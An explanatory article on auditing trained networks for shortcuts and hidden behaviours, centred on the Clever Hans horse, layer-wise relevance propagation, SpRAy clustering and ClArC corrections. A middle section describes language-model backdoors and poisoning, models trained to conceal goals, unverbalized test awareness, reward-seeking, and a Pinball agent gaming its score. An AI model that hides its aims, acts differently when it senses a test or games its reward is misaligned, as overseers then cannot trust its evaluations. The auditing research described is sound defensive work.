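# Auditing trained neural networks for learned shortcuts and hidden behaviours before deployment

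## What it means to audit a trained network

An audit of a trained neural network examines the finished network, before release, for habits that its makers did not intend and that its test results do not reveal. Such a habit is often called a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that became famous in Berlin in 1904. Its owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, asked it questions, and the horse tapped out the answers with its hoof. It seemed to add, read, spell, know the calendar and recognise musical notes. It also answered strangers when von Osten was away, and that September a commission of thirteen men looked for deliberate signals and found none.

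The psychologist Oskar Pfungst solved the puzzle in the following weeks. In *Clever Hans* (1911), he describes mixing questions whose answers the questioner knew with questions whose answers nobody present knew. When the horse was shown a card with a number on it, it tapped correctly in 98% of 42 trials if the questioner had seen the card, and in 8% of 49 trials if nobody had. It got 29 of 31 sums right when the questioner knew the answer, and 3 of 31 when nobody did. In tests with large blinders, it was right 89% of the time when it could see the questioner and 6% when it could not. The horse was responding to posture. People leaned forward a little after asking, to watch the hoof, and jerked their heads up very slightly when the horse reached the right number of taps. Pfungst then made these movements on purpose. He asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and the horse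 tapped 20.

Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, draws the lesson for animal research that whoever knows the answer should not both ask the question and score the reply. Auditors of networks use the rest of Pfungst's method. They separate the suspected cue from the right answer and check whether performance collapses, or they manipulate the cue themselves and check whether the behaviour follows.

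### Why a good test score proves little

Every public performance tested the horse, and it passed because a questioner who knew the answer was nearly always in view. Tests of neural networks often have the same flaw. Developers usually split their data at random into a training set, which the network learns from, and a test set, which they hold back to check it, so the same cues appear in both.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the problem with images of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could tell them apart in at least three ways, by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. A plain network learned position. It did very well on test images with the same layout, but its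 accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects.

Let x be the whole input, y the right answer and z the cue, which is some part of x. According to Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a network can reach a low error by computing a function of z alone whenever P(y | z), the probability of the answer given only the cue, is close to P(y | x) in the training data. A randomly drawn test set has the same P(y | z), so the network scores well there too. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, add that the cue is often also present in the validation data, which developers use to choose between versions of a network, so they can end up choosing the wrong one. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes a medical case in which Liu and colleagues separated Alzheimer's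 patients from healthy speakers with nearly 100% accuracy using only the silent parts of the recordings.

A test set in which the cue no longer correlates with the answer can expose a shortcut, but only if someone has guessed the cue first. Varying the size of the stars and moons would expose a network that counts white pixels, but not one that relies on position. This is the main reason for looking inside the network, or at least at what drove its answers.

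### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, and each unit in the layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights and adds up the products. The layer then passes the results on, usually after a simple step such as replacing negative numbers with zero. For example, a layer with two units might receive the input (2, 1). If the first unit's weights are 0.5 and −3, its sum is 1 − 3 = −2, which becomes 0. If the second unit's weights are 1 and 1, its sum is 3. The list (0, 3) is the layer's activation for this input. The activation changes with the input, but the weights stay the same. In a large network one activation may hold thousands of numbers, and a language model produces a new one at every layer for every token, which is a word or piece of a word.

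Training sets a network's weights by repeating a simple procedure an enormous number of times. A program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The error depends only on the output, so training doesn't favour a network that finds the answer in the intended way over one that uses a shortcut.

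Fine-tuning is further training of a working network, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant, or to specialise a model for a particular kind of work. The base model is the network before the fine-tuning being audited. Both versions have weights of the same shape, so an auditor who has both can subtract one set from the other to find exactly how fine-tuning changed them. It is much harder to determine what effect those changes have on the model's behaviour.

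### Four kinds of habit

A shortcut is reliance on a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces such cues to two origins. Some exist in the world. Waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do, for example, so a classifier can use the background to tell them apart. Others come from how people collected the data, as when one photographer signs all the waterbird pictures. The best-known audit of this kind found a classifier that recognised horses by a photo credit. Networks tend to rely on the cue when it is easier to learn or less noisy than the intended feature, but they do not learn every available cue. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), researchers planted marker phrases in the training questions of a language-model agent. Markers suggestive of web search,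 planted among factual questions, later made the agent run needless searches on mathematics problems. Markers suggestive of programming, planted among mathematics problems, had almost no such effect on factual questions. An auditor looking for shortcuts asks which parts of the input the output depended on, and whether a competent person would have used them.

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone put into the network by tampering with its training, and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. It is like a shortcut made on purpose, but tests miss it because the trigger is absent from the test data, whereas the cue behind an ordinary shortcut is common in the test data and inflates the score. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) notes that a tiny amount of poisoned data can be enough to create a backdoor without reducing the model's accuracy on clean prompts. *Poisoning Attacks on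 LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) warns that typical evaluations can miss a backdoor. The auditor can search for the trigger itself, for the poisoned examples, or for traces in the activations and weights left by the network's special treatment of the trigger.

Fine-tuning a model for one behaviour can produce another as a side effect, even without an attacker or a misleading cue in the usual sense. An early version of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the company's researchers traced this to the training data. For such side effects, the natural thing to study is the difference between the fine-tuned model and its base model, since that difference must contain whatever fine-tuning introduced.

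The last kind consists of concealed aims and unspoken reasoning about the grader. A model may pursue a goal that it denies when asked, or behave well because something in the prompt marks the situation as a test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained language models to conceal such things so that auditors could practise on them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) defines the testing case as an internal state that reflects recognition of a test without causing the model to acknowledge it in writing. The auditor therefore looks for a mismatch between what the activations encode and what the model writes.

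There is some evidence that the activations do carry this information. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes, small classifiers that take activations as input, which distinguished tests from ordinary use in every model tried, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen test higher than a randomly chosen piece of ordinary use. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1, so a probe that reached only 0.7 would be a weak detector. Another approach, close to Pfungst's, examines behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers change what a model believes its grader rewards so that it conflicts with what the user wants, then see which of the two the model follows.

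### What the auditor holds

Which of these searches is possible depends on the evidence to hand.

| Evidence | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Outputs | Send chosen inputs, compare the replies, search for inputs that cause failures |
| Activations | Train probes, or break an activation into nameable features with a sparse autoencoder |
| Weights | Trace an output back through the network, alter or fine-tune the network, look for structure without running any input |
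| Base model | Subtract weights, or compare the two models' activations on the same text |
| Training data | Look for cues and poisoned examples, trace a behaviour to its source |

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use the standard terms for an auditor's level of access. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access lets auditors inspect weights and activations and fine-tune the model. They add "outside-the-box" access for documents, code and training data. They argue against relying on outputs because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they must guess where to look and miss failures such as backdoors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that black-box results are faithful to how the system acts in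 practice, whereas findings about its internals still need interpretation. It also observes that white-box access typically excludes the training data.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much each of the three helps an audit. They trained probes to detect lies by four open language models of 24 to 72 billion weights. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the probes' average AUROC was 0.90. With the activations of one hidden layer, it was 0.92 on only 100 transcripts and 0.98 on 3,000. Further layers added little. For estimating how differently a small classifier treats two groups of people, more queries and larger probes helped more than access did. This makes sense because that difference is a property of the classifier's outputs.

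In the same study, lie probes given all the available data and layers averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, which mostly came from a system prompt telling the model to deceive. They averaged 0.67 on kinds of lie that arose differently. The probes may have learned a shortcut, which is a risk for any tool that learns from examples.

Outside auditors rarely get to choose their level of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access to the leading systems as often limited to black-box queries and dependent on the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) outlines a fuller level of access that includes activations, custom fine-tuning and a breakdown of the training data, but presents only a more modest level as clearly feasible for developers today.

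### What "spectral" means

Several audit methods have "spectral" in their names. The word refers to finding structure in a large set of numbers at once. For example, suppose an auditor has heatmaps for four images, each showing how much every pixel contributed to the network's answer, and scores how similar each pair of heatmaps is, from 0 to 1.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
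| **B** | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| **C** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying this matrix by the list (1, 1, 1, 0) gives (2.6, 2.6, 2.6, 0), because each of the first three rows gives 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 and the last gives 0. The result is the original list multiplied by 2.6. A list that a matrix only scales is an eigenvector of that matrix, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The other eigenvalues are 1, whose eigenvector has a nonzero entry only for D, and 0.2, which occurs twice. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the main direction, and its nonzero entries correspond to A, B and C, the images that share a pattern.

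The shared pattern has the largest eigenvalue because its similarities add up. With ten matching images instead of three, that eigenvalue would be 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, while an image that resembles nothing else would still account for only 1. Somebody has to check whether the pattern is a fault, because A, B and C may all highlight a watermark or all highlight the horse. A fault that affects a handful of images among thousands may also have a much smaller eigenvalue than the main pattern.

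Many tables of numbers are not square, such as one with a row for each image and a column for each number in its activation. Singular vectors serve the same purpose for these tables. They come in pairs, in which one vector is a pattern across the columns and the other gives how strongly each row follows that pattern. A singular value gives the pair's overall strength. If the auditor first subtracts the average row from every row, the pair with the largest singular value gives the direction in which the rows differ most. "Spectral" also refers to frequencies. Any image is a sum of coarse and fine waves, and a faint regular pattern that is hard to see in the pixels can stand out as a peak at one frequency.

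Auditors have applied these ideas to the similarities between heatmaps, the frequencies in images, a network's activations on a set of inputs, and the change in weights from base model to fine-tuned model. The method suits the weight change particularly well when developers fine-tune with a low-rank adapter, a small add-on to each weight matrix. Sheshadri and colleagues used adapters of rank 64, so each adapter's change to a matrix with thousands of rows has at most 64 nonzero singular values.

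### Hit rates and false alarms

The hit rate and the false alarm rate describe how well a detector works. The hit rate is the share of faulty items that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags. To work out how likely a flagged item is to be faulty, an auditor also needs to know how common faults are.

Suppose a scanner detects 90% of networks with backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of those without. If an auditor runs it on 2,000 networks, of which 20 have a backdoor, it flags 18 of the 20 and 99 of the other 1,980. Only 18 of the 117 alarms, or about 15%, are real. If only 2 of the 2,000 networks had a backdoor, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real. Even with 20 backdoored networks, the scanner would have to wrongly flag only about 0.9% of the others for half its alarms to be real.

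Researchers who build a test collection often plant a fault in half of the networks. The same scanner would raise 900 correct alarms and 50 false ones on a collection of 1,000 faulty and 1,000 sound networks, so 95% of its alarms would be correct.

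## The horse classifier that relied on a photo credit

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. The photographs are labelled with 20 classes of object, such as person, car, boat and horse. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, audited two classifiers that performed well on it. One was a deep neural network that was first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that is not a deep network. It compares small patches of a picture with 256 typical patterns and feeds the results into a single linear formula.

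The two classifiers were almost equally good at recognising horses. Their average precision, which is 100 if a classifier ranks every horse picture above every other picture, was 81.6 for the network and 80.5 for the Fisher vector classifier. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner of the picture, which contained a source tag, a small printed credit. About a fifth of the horse pictures in both the training and test sets had such a tag because they came from the same horse-themed website, and nobody had noticed this in almost a decade.

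The researchers then tested this by editing some pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output hardly changed. They also put a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse in this picture, but when they pasted the tag into the corner, it classified the picture as a horse. The car test is more convincing because the two versions differed only in the tag and neither contained a horse.

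The same classifier relied on similar shortcuts in other classes. It recognised boats mainly by the water in the lower part of the picture, and counted boats that blocked the view of the water as evidence against the label. It classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane, while the network still found evidence of a boat in the outline of the wreck. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the Fisher vector design, which processes regions of the picture separately and so makes it easy to learn that something useful tends to be in one corner. They also point to the network's earlier training on ImageNet, which has classes for zebras and sorrel horses. The network could therefore already recognise horse-like animals before it saw the tagged pictures.

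### How layer-wise relevance propagation works

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that divides a classifier's output among the pixels. Suppose the output for "horse" on a picture x is f(x). LRP gives each pixel p a relevance Rₚ, which is its attribution, in such a way that

Σₚ Rₚ = f(x).

This is the conservation rule. A pixel with positive relevance counted towards "horse" and one with negative relevance counted against it.

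To find these numbers, LRP works backwards through the network. It starts with all the relevance at the output, and each unit passes its relevance back to the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If unit i has activation aᵢ and the weight from i to j is wᵢⱼ, its contribution to j is usually zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ. The relevance of unit i is then

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ.

The fraction is unit i's share of everything that flowed into unit j. The outer sum adds up the relevance i receives from all the units it fed. The shares for each j add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, down to the pixels.

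Suppose a unit has a relevance of 6, its two inputs are 2 and 1, and both weights are 1. The inputs contribute 2 and 1 out of a total of 3, so the first receives 4 of the relevance and the second receives 2. If the first input also feeds another unit that passes back 1, the first input's total relevance is 5.

Negative weights can make the inputs' shares much larger in magnitude than the relevance being divided. If the second weight is −1.5 instead of 1, the contributions are 2 and −1.5, which sum to only 0.5. The first input would then receive 2/0.5 × 6 = 24 and the second −18. These shares still add up to 6, but their magnitudes would grow without limit as the sum of the contributions approached zero.

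LRP therefore comes in several versions. For the PASCAL VOC network, the researchers used one that gives the positive contributions a total of twice the unit's relevance and the negative ones a total of minus the unit's relevance, which makes 12 and −6 here. For networks that played video games, they divided the relevance among the positive contributions alone, giving 6 and 0. Both versions satisfy the conservation rule, but they would produce different heatmaps for the same decision, so an auditor should treat a heatmap as a reason to run a test like the one with the car.

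LRP also differs from sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. The researchers compared the two on networks learning to play Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. After roughly 40 rounds of training, the networks began to dig tunnels at the sides of the wall so the ball could bounce around behind it. LRP assigned more and more relevance to the tunnels as the networks learned this strategy, while sensitivity analysis assigned them none.

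### Sorting the heatmaps into clusters

Looking at heatmaps one by one is slow, and an auditor who opened only untagged horse pictures would not learn about the tag. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in the same study, groups all the heatmaps for a class by similarity, so an auditor needs to look at only a few from each group.

The researchers first computed a heatmap for every picture in the class. They then shrank each heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell. Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.

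The third step is spectral clustering. The program links each heatmap to the few others that resemble it most and records the links in a matrix W, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. A second matrix, D, has each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The graph Laplacian is L = D − W.

Take a list with one number per heatmap. Multiplying L by this list gives, for each heatmap, the sum of the differences between its number and the numbers of the heatmaps linked to it. Suppose a cluster has no links to heatmaps outside it, and the list has a 1 for every heatmap in the cluster and a 0 for all the others. Linked heatmaps then have equal numbers, so all the differences are zero and the list is an eigenvector of L with eigenvalue 0. Each separate cluster adds one such eigenvalue.

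The four heatmaps from the earlier example show this on a small scale. If A, B and C are linked to each other and D is linked to nothing, L turns both (1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) into a list of zeros, so it has two zero eigenvalues, one for each cluster. The largest eigenvalue of the similarity matrix indicated the shared pattern, but in the Laplacian the smallest eigenvalues indicate the clusters.

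Real clusters usually have a few links between them, which raises some of these eigenvalues slightly above zero. The fourth step is therefore to look for the eigengap, a sudden jump in the sorted list. Here are three invented lists, each starting with the smallest eigenvalue.

| Class | Smallest eigenvalues | Differences | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.38, 0.42 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.01, **0.33**, 0.04 | 4 |
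| 2 | 0, 0.31, 0.36, 0.40, 0.43, 0.47 | **0.31**, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.04 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0.07, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.37 | 0.07, 0.08, 0.07, 0.08, 0.07 | unclear |

In class 1 the jump comes after the fourth eigenvalue, so there are four clusters. Class 3 has no clear jump. The researchers produced this situation on purpose by drawing points from four distributions that overlapped more and more. The jump after the fourth eigenvalue was obvious at first but had disappeared by the time they overlapped heavily.

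Once the number of clusters is known, an ordinary clustering algorithm uses the eigenvectors to assign each heatmap to a cluster. A person then looks at examples from each cluster and works out what they have in common.

### Horses, aeroplanes and pinball

For the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps, there were clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. The researchers identified four strategies:

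- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting a source tag in an upright picture
- detecting wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of horse riding
- detecting a source tag in a wide picture

The tag probably formed two clusters because shrinking pictures of different shapes to the same size puts it in different parts of the grid. SpRAy compares where the relevance lies, so it can split one shortcut into several clusters. The tag stood out only in the heatmaps of the classifier that used it. The same procedure found only one main cluster of horses when applied to the pictures themselves or to the network's heatmaps.

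Accuracy figures alone can mislead an auditor. Both classifiers recognised a larger share of the horses in pictures with hurdles, but according to the heatmaps, only the Fisher vector classifier relied on the hurdles. Pictures with hurdles tend to show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and the network was responding to the horse and the rider's knees.

SpRAy also revealed that the network relied on padding to classify some aeroplane pictures, which the researchers had missed when they went through heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand. The network accepts only square pictures, so they had extended the photographs by copying the edge pixels outwards. For an aeroplane in the sky, this produces plain blue strips above and below the photograph. The eigenvalues for the aeroplane class had unusually large gaps, and in one small cluster the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges.

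To test whether the network was using the strips, the researchers tried other ways of making the pictures square. Every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score, random noise the most and sky-blue padding the least. Adding sky-blue strips to pictures without aeroplanes raised the score, more so when the strips were above and below the picture than when they were at the sides. The network did use the strips, but most of its relevance for aeroplanes still fell on the aeroplanes. The developers had introduced the cue while preparing the pictures, so inspecting the original photographs would not have revealed it.

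The third case was a network that played Video Pinball, another Atari game, better than people. The heatmaps showed no relevance on the flippers, the levers that players use to keep the ball in play. The network steered the ball entirely by nudging the table, gently enough never to trigger the tilt penalty. On a real machine, a few strong nudges would end the turn. The network first sent the ball through a passage at the top right exactly four times, which earned an extra ball. Then it moved the ball to the top left and sent it through a scoring passage again and again.

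When the researchers applied SpRAy to about 95 seconds of play, the heatmaps fell into three main clusters. One covered the opening phase at the top right, and the other two covered the repeated scoring, one with the ball high and the other with it low. A viewer could have seen the table moving, but would have needed to watch many more games to be sure that the network never used the flippers.

Nobody had planted these shortcuts, so the audit is good evidence that heatmaps can reveal accidental ones, at least in small image classifiers where the cue has a definite place in the picture. But SpRAy can sort only what the heatmaps contain, and in some later tests the heatmaps did not show the shortcut at all.

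### Ranking a thousand classes

The researchers could inspect the eigenvalues of 20 classes by eye, but the standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes and more than a million pictures. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) replaced this inspection with a score. For each class, their program sorts the heatmaps into clusters in several ways, measures how far apart the clusters are compared with the spread inside each one, and averages the results. A high score means the network reached the same answer on clearly different grounds for different pictures.

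They first tried the method on handwritten digits with a planted cue. They coloured a fifth of the examples of one digit, trained a network on the result, and repeated this for each of the ten digits. The method gave six of the ten networks a high score. Five of the six fell below 30% accuracy when the researchers coloured all the test digits, so those networks had learned to rely on the colour. The sixth, for the digit 1, was much less affected. The method also missed the network trained with coloured 8s, which often mistook other coloured digits for an 8 but had a score close to zero.

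The researchers examined VGG-16, a widely used image network, on ImageNet. To check the ranking, they inspected the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest-scoring and 63 chosen at random for suspicious artefacts. Among the top 20, higher scores predicted artefacts well. In the other two sets, the ranking predicted them little better than chance, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained artefacts, so a low score does not rule them out.

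The artefacts they found included:

- a watermark in the corner of garbage truck pictures
- Chinese characters across the middle of pictures of cartons
- a second watermark at the bottom right of cartons, which also appeared in many other classes
- a grey border around pictures of mountain bikes
- mannequin heads in pictures of stoles (long scarves)
- the same computer-drawn laptop lid with different designs printed on it
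- bare male torsos in pictures of swimming trunks

The researchers also computed attributions for the network's inner layers and sorted them the same way. Simple artefacts such as the laptop lid and the grey border separated best at the input. The torsos, which vary in position and appearance from picture to picture, separated best in an intermediate layer.

### Removing the artefact from the network

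The clusters can also help repair the model, because they indicate which pictures contain the artefact. Anders and colleagues proposed two methods, together called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC).

Augmentative ClArC trains the network further on pictures in which the artefact appears in all the classes. If Chinese characters can appear over any object, they no longer indicate a carton. On the coloured digits, the original networks scored about 99% on ordinary test data, but some fell to 10% when every digit was coloured. After the extra training, the networks did almost equally well on both.

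The results on ImageNet were mixed. The researchers pasted each artefact into every test picture and compared the corrected network with one that had received the same amount of ordinary training. With the cutting pattern of a jigsaw puzzle, the ordinary network's accuracy collapsed, while the corrected one still reached about 50%. The correction also clearly helped with the Chinese characters. It made almost no difference for the garbage truck watermark, which had hardly affected the ordinary network anyway. A watermark can form a distinct cluster without having much influence on the network's accuracy. None of these corrections noticeably reduced accuracy on normal pictures.

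Projective ClArC needs no further training. It starts with activations from one layer for pictures with and without the artefact. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two sets, which gives a direction v, of length 1, that represents the artefact. If z is the average activation of the clean pictures, the method replaces every activation a with

h(a) = a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v.

This sets the amount of artefact to its average in clean pictures and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, if v is (1, 0), the clean average is (1, 3) and a picture's activation is (5, 2), the corrected activation is (1, 2). The method assumes that whatever the network needs for its real task lies at right angles to v.

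The researchers applied it to a network that classified photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, brightly coloured plasters appeared only beside harmless moles, so the network could treat a plaster as evidence that a lesion was harmless and miss a cancer. Adding the plaster direction to the activations in one layer reduced the average probability that the network gave to the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.30. The correction raised it back to 0.96, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the correction removed the same direction that the researchers had just added. Heatmaps of real photographs with plasters provide better evidence. They showed that relevance moved from the plaster to the mole when the correction was applied in a later layer.

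A network that classified people in photographs by sex was harder to correct. It used shirt collars as a sign of a man, and the direction meant to represent collars, which was derived only from pictures of men, also captured visible ears. The correction biased the network towards "female" overall and did not reliably reduce the relevance of collars worn by women.

### Using the clusters when data are scarce

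In a study from April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested how well such corrections work when there is little data and the cue almost always agrees with the answer, as often happens in medicine. They trained small networks on nine data sets, most with only 800 training pictures and 200 validation pictures. In the "symmetric" versions, the cue matched the answer in 98% of cases. That left two small groups of exceptions, such as smiling faces without the watermark that usually accompanied a smile. Each group had eight training pictures and two validation pictures.

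The uncorrected networks seemed accurate until the researchers tested the groups separately. One network had to judge whether a small square was dark or bright, and the brightness of the background was the misleading cue. It scored 97.5% on the validation pictures, but on the test pictures its accuracy averaged 51.1% across the four combinations of square and background, barely better than guessing.

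Most correction methods need to know which group each picture belongs to. The researchers ran those methods once with the true groups and once with groups that they had derived from SpRAy clusters. They tested five methods:

- Deep Feature Reweighting retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group.
- Group DRO trains the whole network further, with more weight on the groups where it does worst.
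- Projective ClArC removes the cue's direction, as described above, here with some further training.
- Right Reason ClArC trains the network further with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction.
- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation creates altered pictures that change the network's answer and asks an expert whether the true answer has changed too. Where it has not, the picture joins the training data with its original label.

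The last method does not need the groups. The table gives average group accuracy on six of the data sets, with the true groups given to the methods that need them. The final column shows whether SpRAy produced groups good enough to use instead.

| Task and misleading cue | Uncorrected | Reweighting | Group DRO | Projective ClArC | Right Reason ClArC | Counterfactual | SpRAy groups usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
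| Square brightness; background (symmetric) | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 | yes |
| Smiling; watermark opacity (symmetric) | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 | no |
| Blond hair; sex (symmetric) | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 | no |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour tint (symmetric) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 | no |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour tint (asymmetric) | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 | yes |
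| Maturity of ovarian follicle; its size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 | yes |

The counterfactual method was the best on six of the nine data sets, but it used a second network, trained on balanced data, in place of the human expert. Its lead therefore depends on an expert who can judge the altered pictures reliably. It also brought no improvement on the asymmetric version of the tissue data, in which only one group was very small. Reweighting, one of the simplest methods, did best there.

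SpRAy failed to produce usable groups for four of the nine data sets. Blond hair was hard because a person's sex affects many parts of a face at once, so the heatmaps did not fall into clear clusters. Where the clusters were usable, the corrections generally worked less well than with the true groups. Some runs did better with SpRAy's imperfect groups, which Delzer and Bender take as a sign that the results were unstable. They chose which version of each corrected network to keep by its average group accuracy on the validation pictures. When a group has only two pictures, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a single picture could decide which version they kept.

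A more basic problem for auditors is that the researchers already knew what cue they were looking for, and for some data sets they still had to try many layers and settings before they found acceptable clusters. They doubt that someone who didn't know the cue would have found them. Their results are better evidence about correcting a known shortcut than about discovering an unknown one.

### Deciding whether a cluster is a fault

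A cluster shows that the network treats some pictures alike, but a person still has to decide whether it should. In the ImageNet audit, the two most distinct of the 32 clusters in the layer where they separated best consisted of valid pictures of swimming trunks. The cluster of bare torsos, which revealed the shortcut, came third. A program that removed whatever stood out most would have damaged the network's ability to recognise swimming trunks and left the shortcut in place.

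The decision can require specialist knowledge. In the follicle data, large follicles are usually more mature, so a layperson might think size is sensible to use. A specialist would know that the correct criterion is the number of cell layers around the follicle. Even for everyday objects, Anders and colleagues acknowledge that their list of suspicious ImageNet classes reflects their subjective understanding of the pictures.

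Whether a behaviour is a fault can also depend on what the network is for. The Pinball network broke none of the game's rules, and Lapuschkin and colleagues call its nudging a rational way to maximise the score. The same nudging would be a fault in a network meant to play on a real table.

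## Shortcuts that heatmaps do not show

Once a heatmap had highlighted the photo credit, anyone could see that it had nothing to do with horses. Other shortcuts are harder to recognise because they affect the whole picture, as a slight blur does, or because they are absent from the pictures the auditor opens. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations of a network's answers help in these cases. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), by some of the same researchers, had shown that heatmaps can confirm a shortcut that someone already suspects. In the 2022 study's scenario, an engineer receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag.

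### Testing explanations on known shortcuts

The researchers trained networks on three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and telling ten dog breeds apart. They used a small network and ResNet-50, a common larger one. To plant a shortcut, they altered the training pictures of a single class, such as the hands of children before puberty, by adding a hospital tag or a pattern of stripes, or by blurring the background.

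They then checked that each network had learned its shortcut. If j is the altered class, their score is

P(the answer is j after adding the cue | the answer was not j before).

A network counted as relying on the cue if the score was above 0.85. The sound networks used for comparison scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

They tested three kinds of explanation:

- Heatmaps from four methods. The simplest was the gradient, a form of sensitivity analysis. The others were variants of it called SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation.
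- TCAV, which measures how sensitive the network is to a concept chosen by the user. The user supplies example pictures of the concept, a linear classifier finds the matching direction in the activations, and the score indicates how far a step in that direction raises the output for a class.
- Influence functions, which estimate which training pictures had the most effect on the network's answer to a given test picture.

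The researchers scored each heatmap by its similarity to an ideal one that marks only the cue. Identical images score 1. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across the four methods.

| Task | Tag, network relies on it | Tag, sound network | Blur, network relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.13–0.21 |
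| Knee arthritis | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.13–0.31 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.29–0.35 |

The heatmaps marked the tag fairly well and the blur badly. (An appendix table gives much higher figures, 0.49 to 0.92, for what appears to be the same comparison on bone age with blur. The paper does not explain the difference, but its conclusions match the lower figures.) The heatmaps of sound networks also highlighted the tag. For dog breeds, the gradient heatmaps of sound networks were slightly closer to the ideal than those of networks that used the tag (0.76 against 0.71). A highlighted mark is therefore weak evidence that a network uses it until someone adds or removes the mark and checks whether the answer changes.

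The researchers also compared the two kinds of network on ordinary pictures without the cue, which might be all an unsuspecting auditor has. On bone age, three of the four methods gave heatmaps that were only weakly similar between the networks with the tag shortcut and the sound ones. This revealed a difference between the networks, but the heatmaps could not highlight a tag that was not in the picture, and an auditor rarely has a sound network for comparison. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods could reliably reveal an unknown shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a different way of scoring explanations and argues that some may be effective even when the shortcut is unknown.

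TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but struggled with the blur even then. When they tested only the parts of the hand and wrist that a radiologist would examine, a statistical test could not distinguish the networks with shortcuts from those without. However, TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps.

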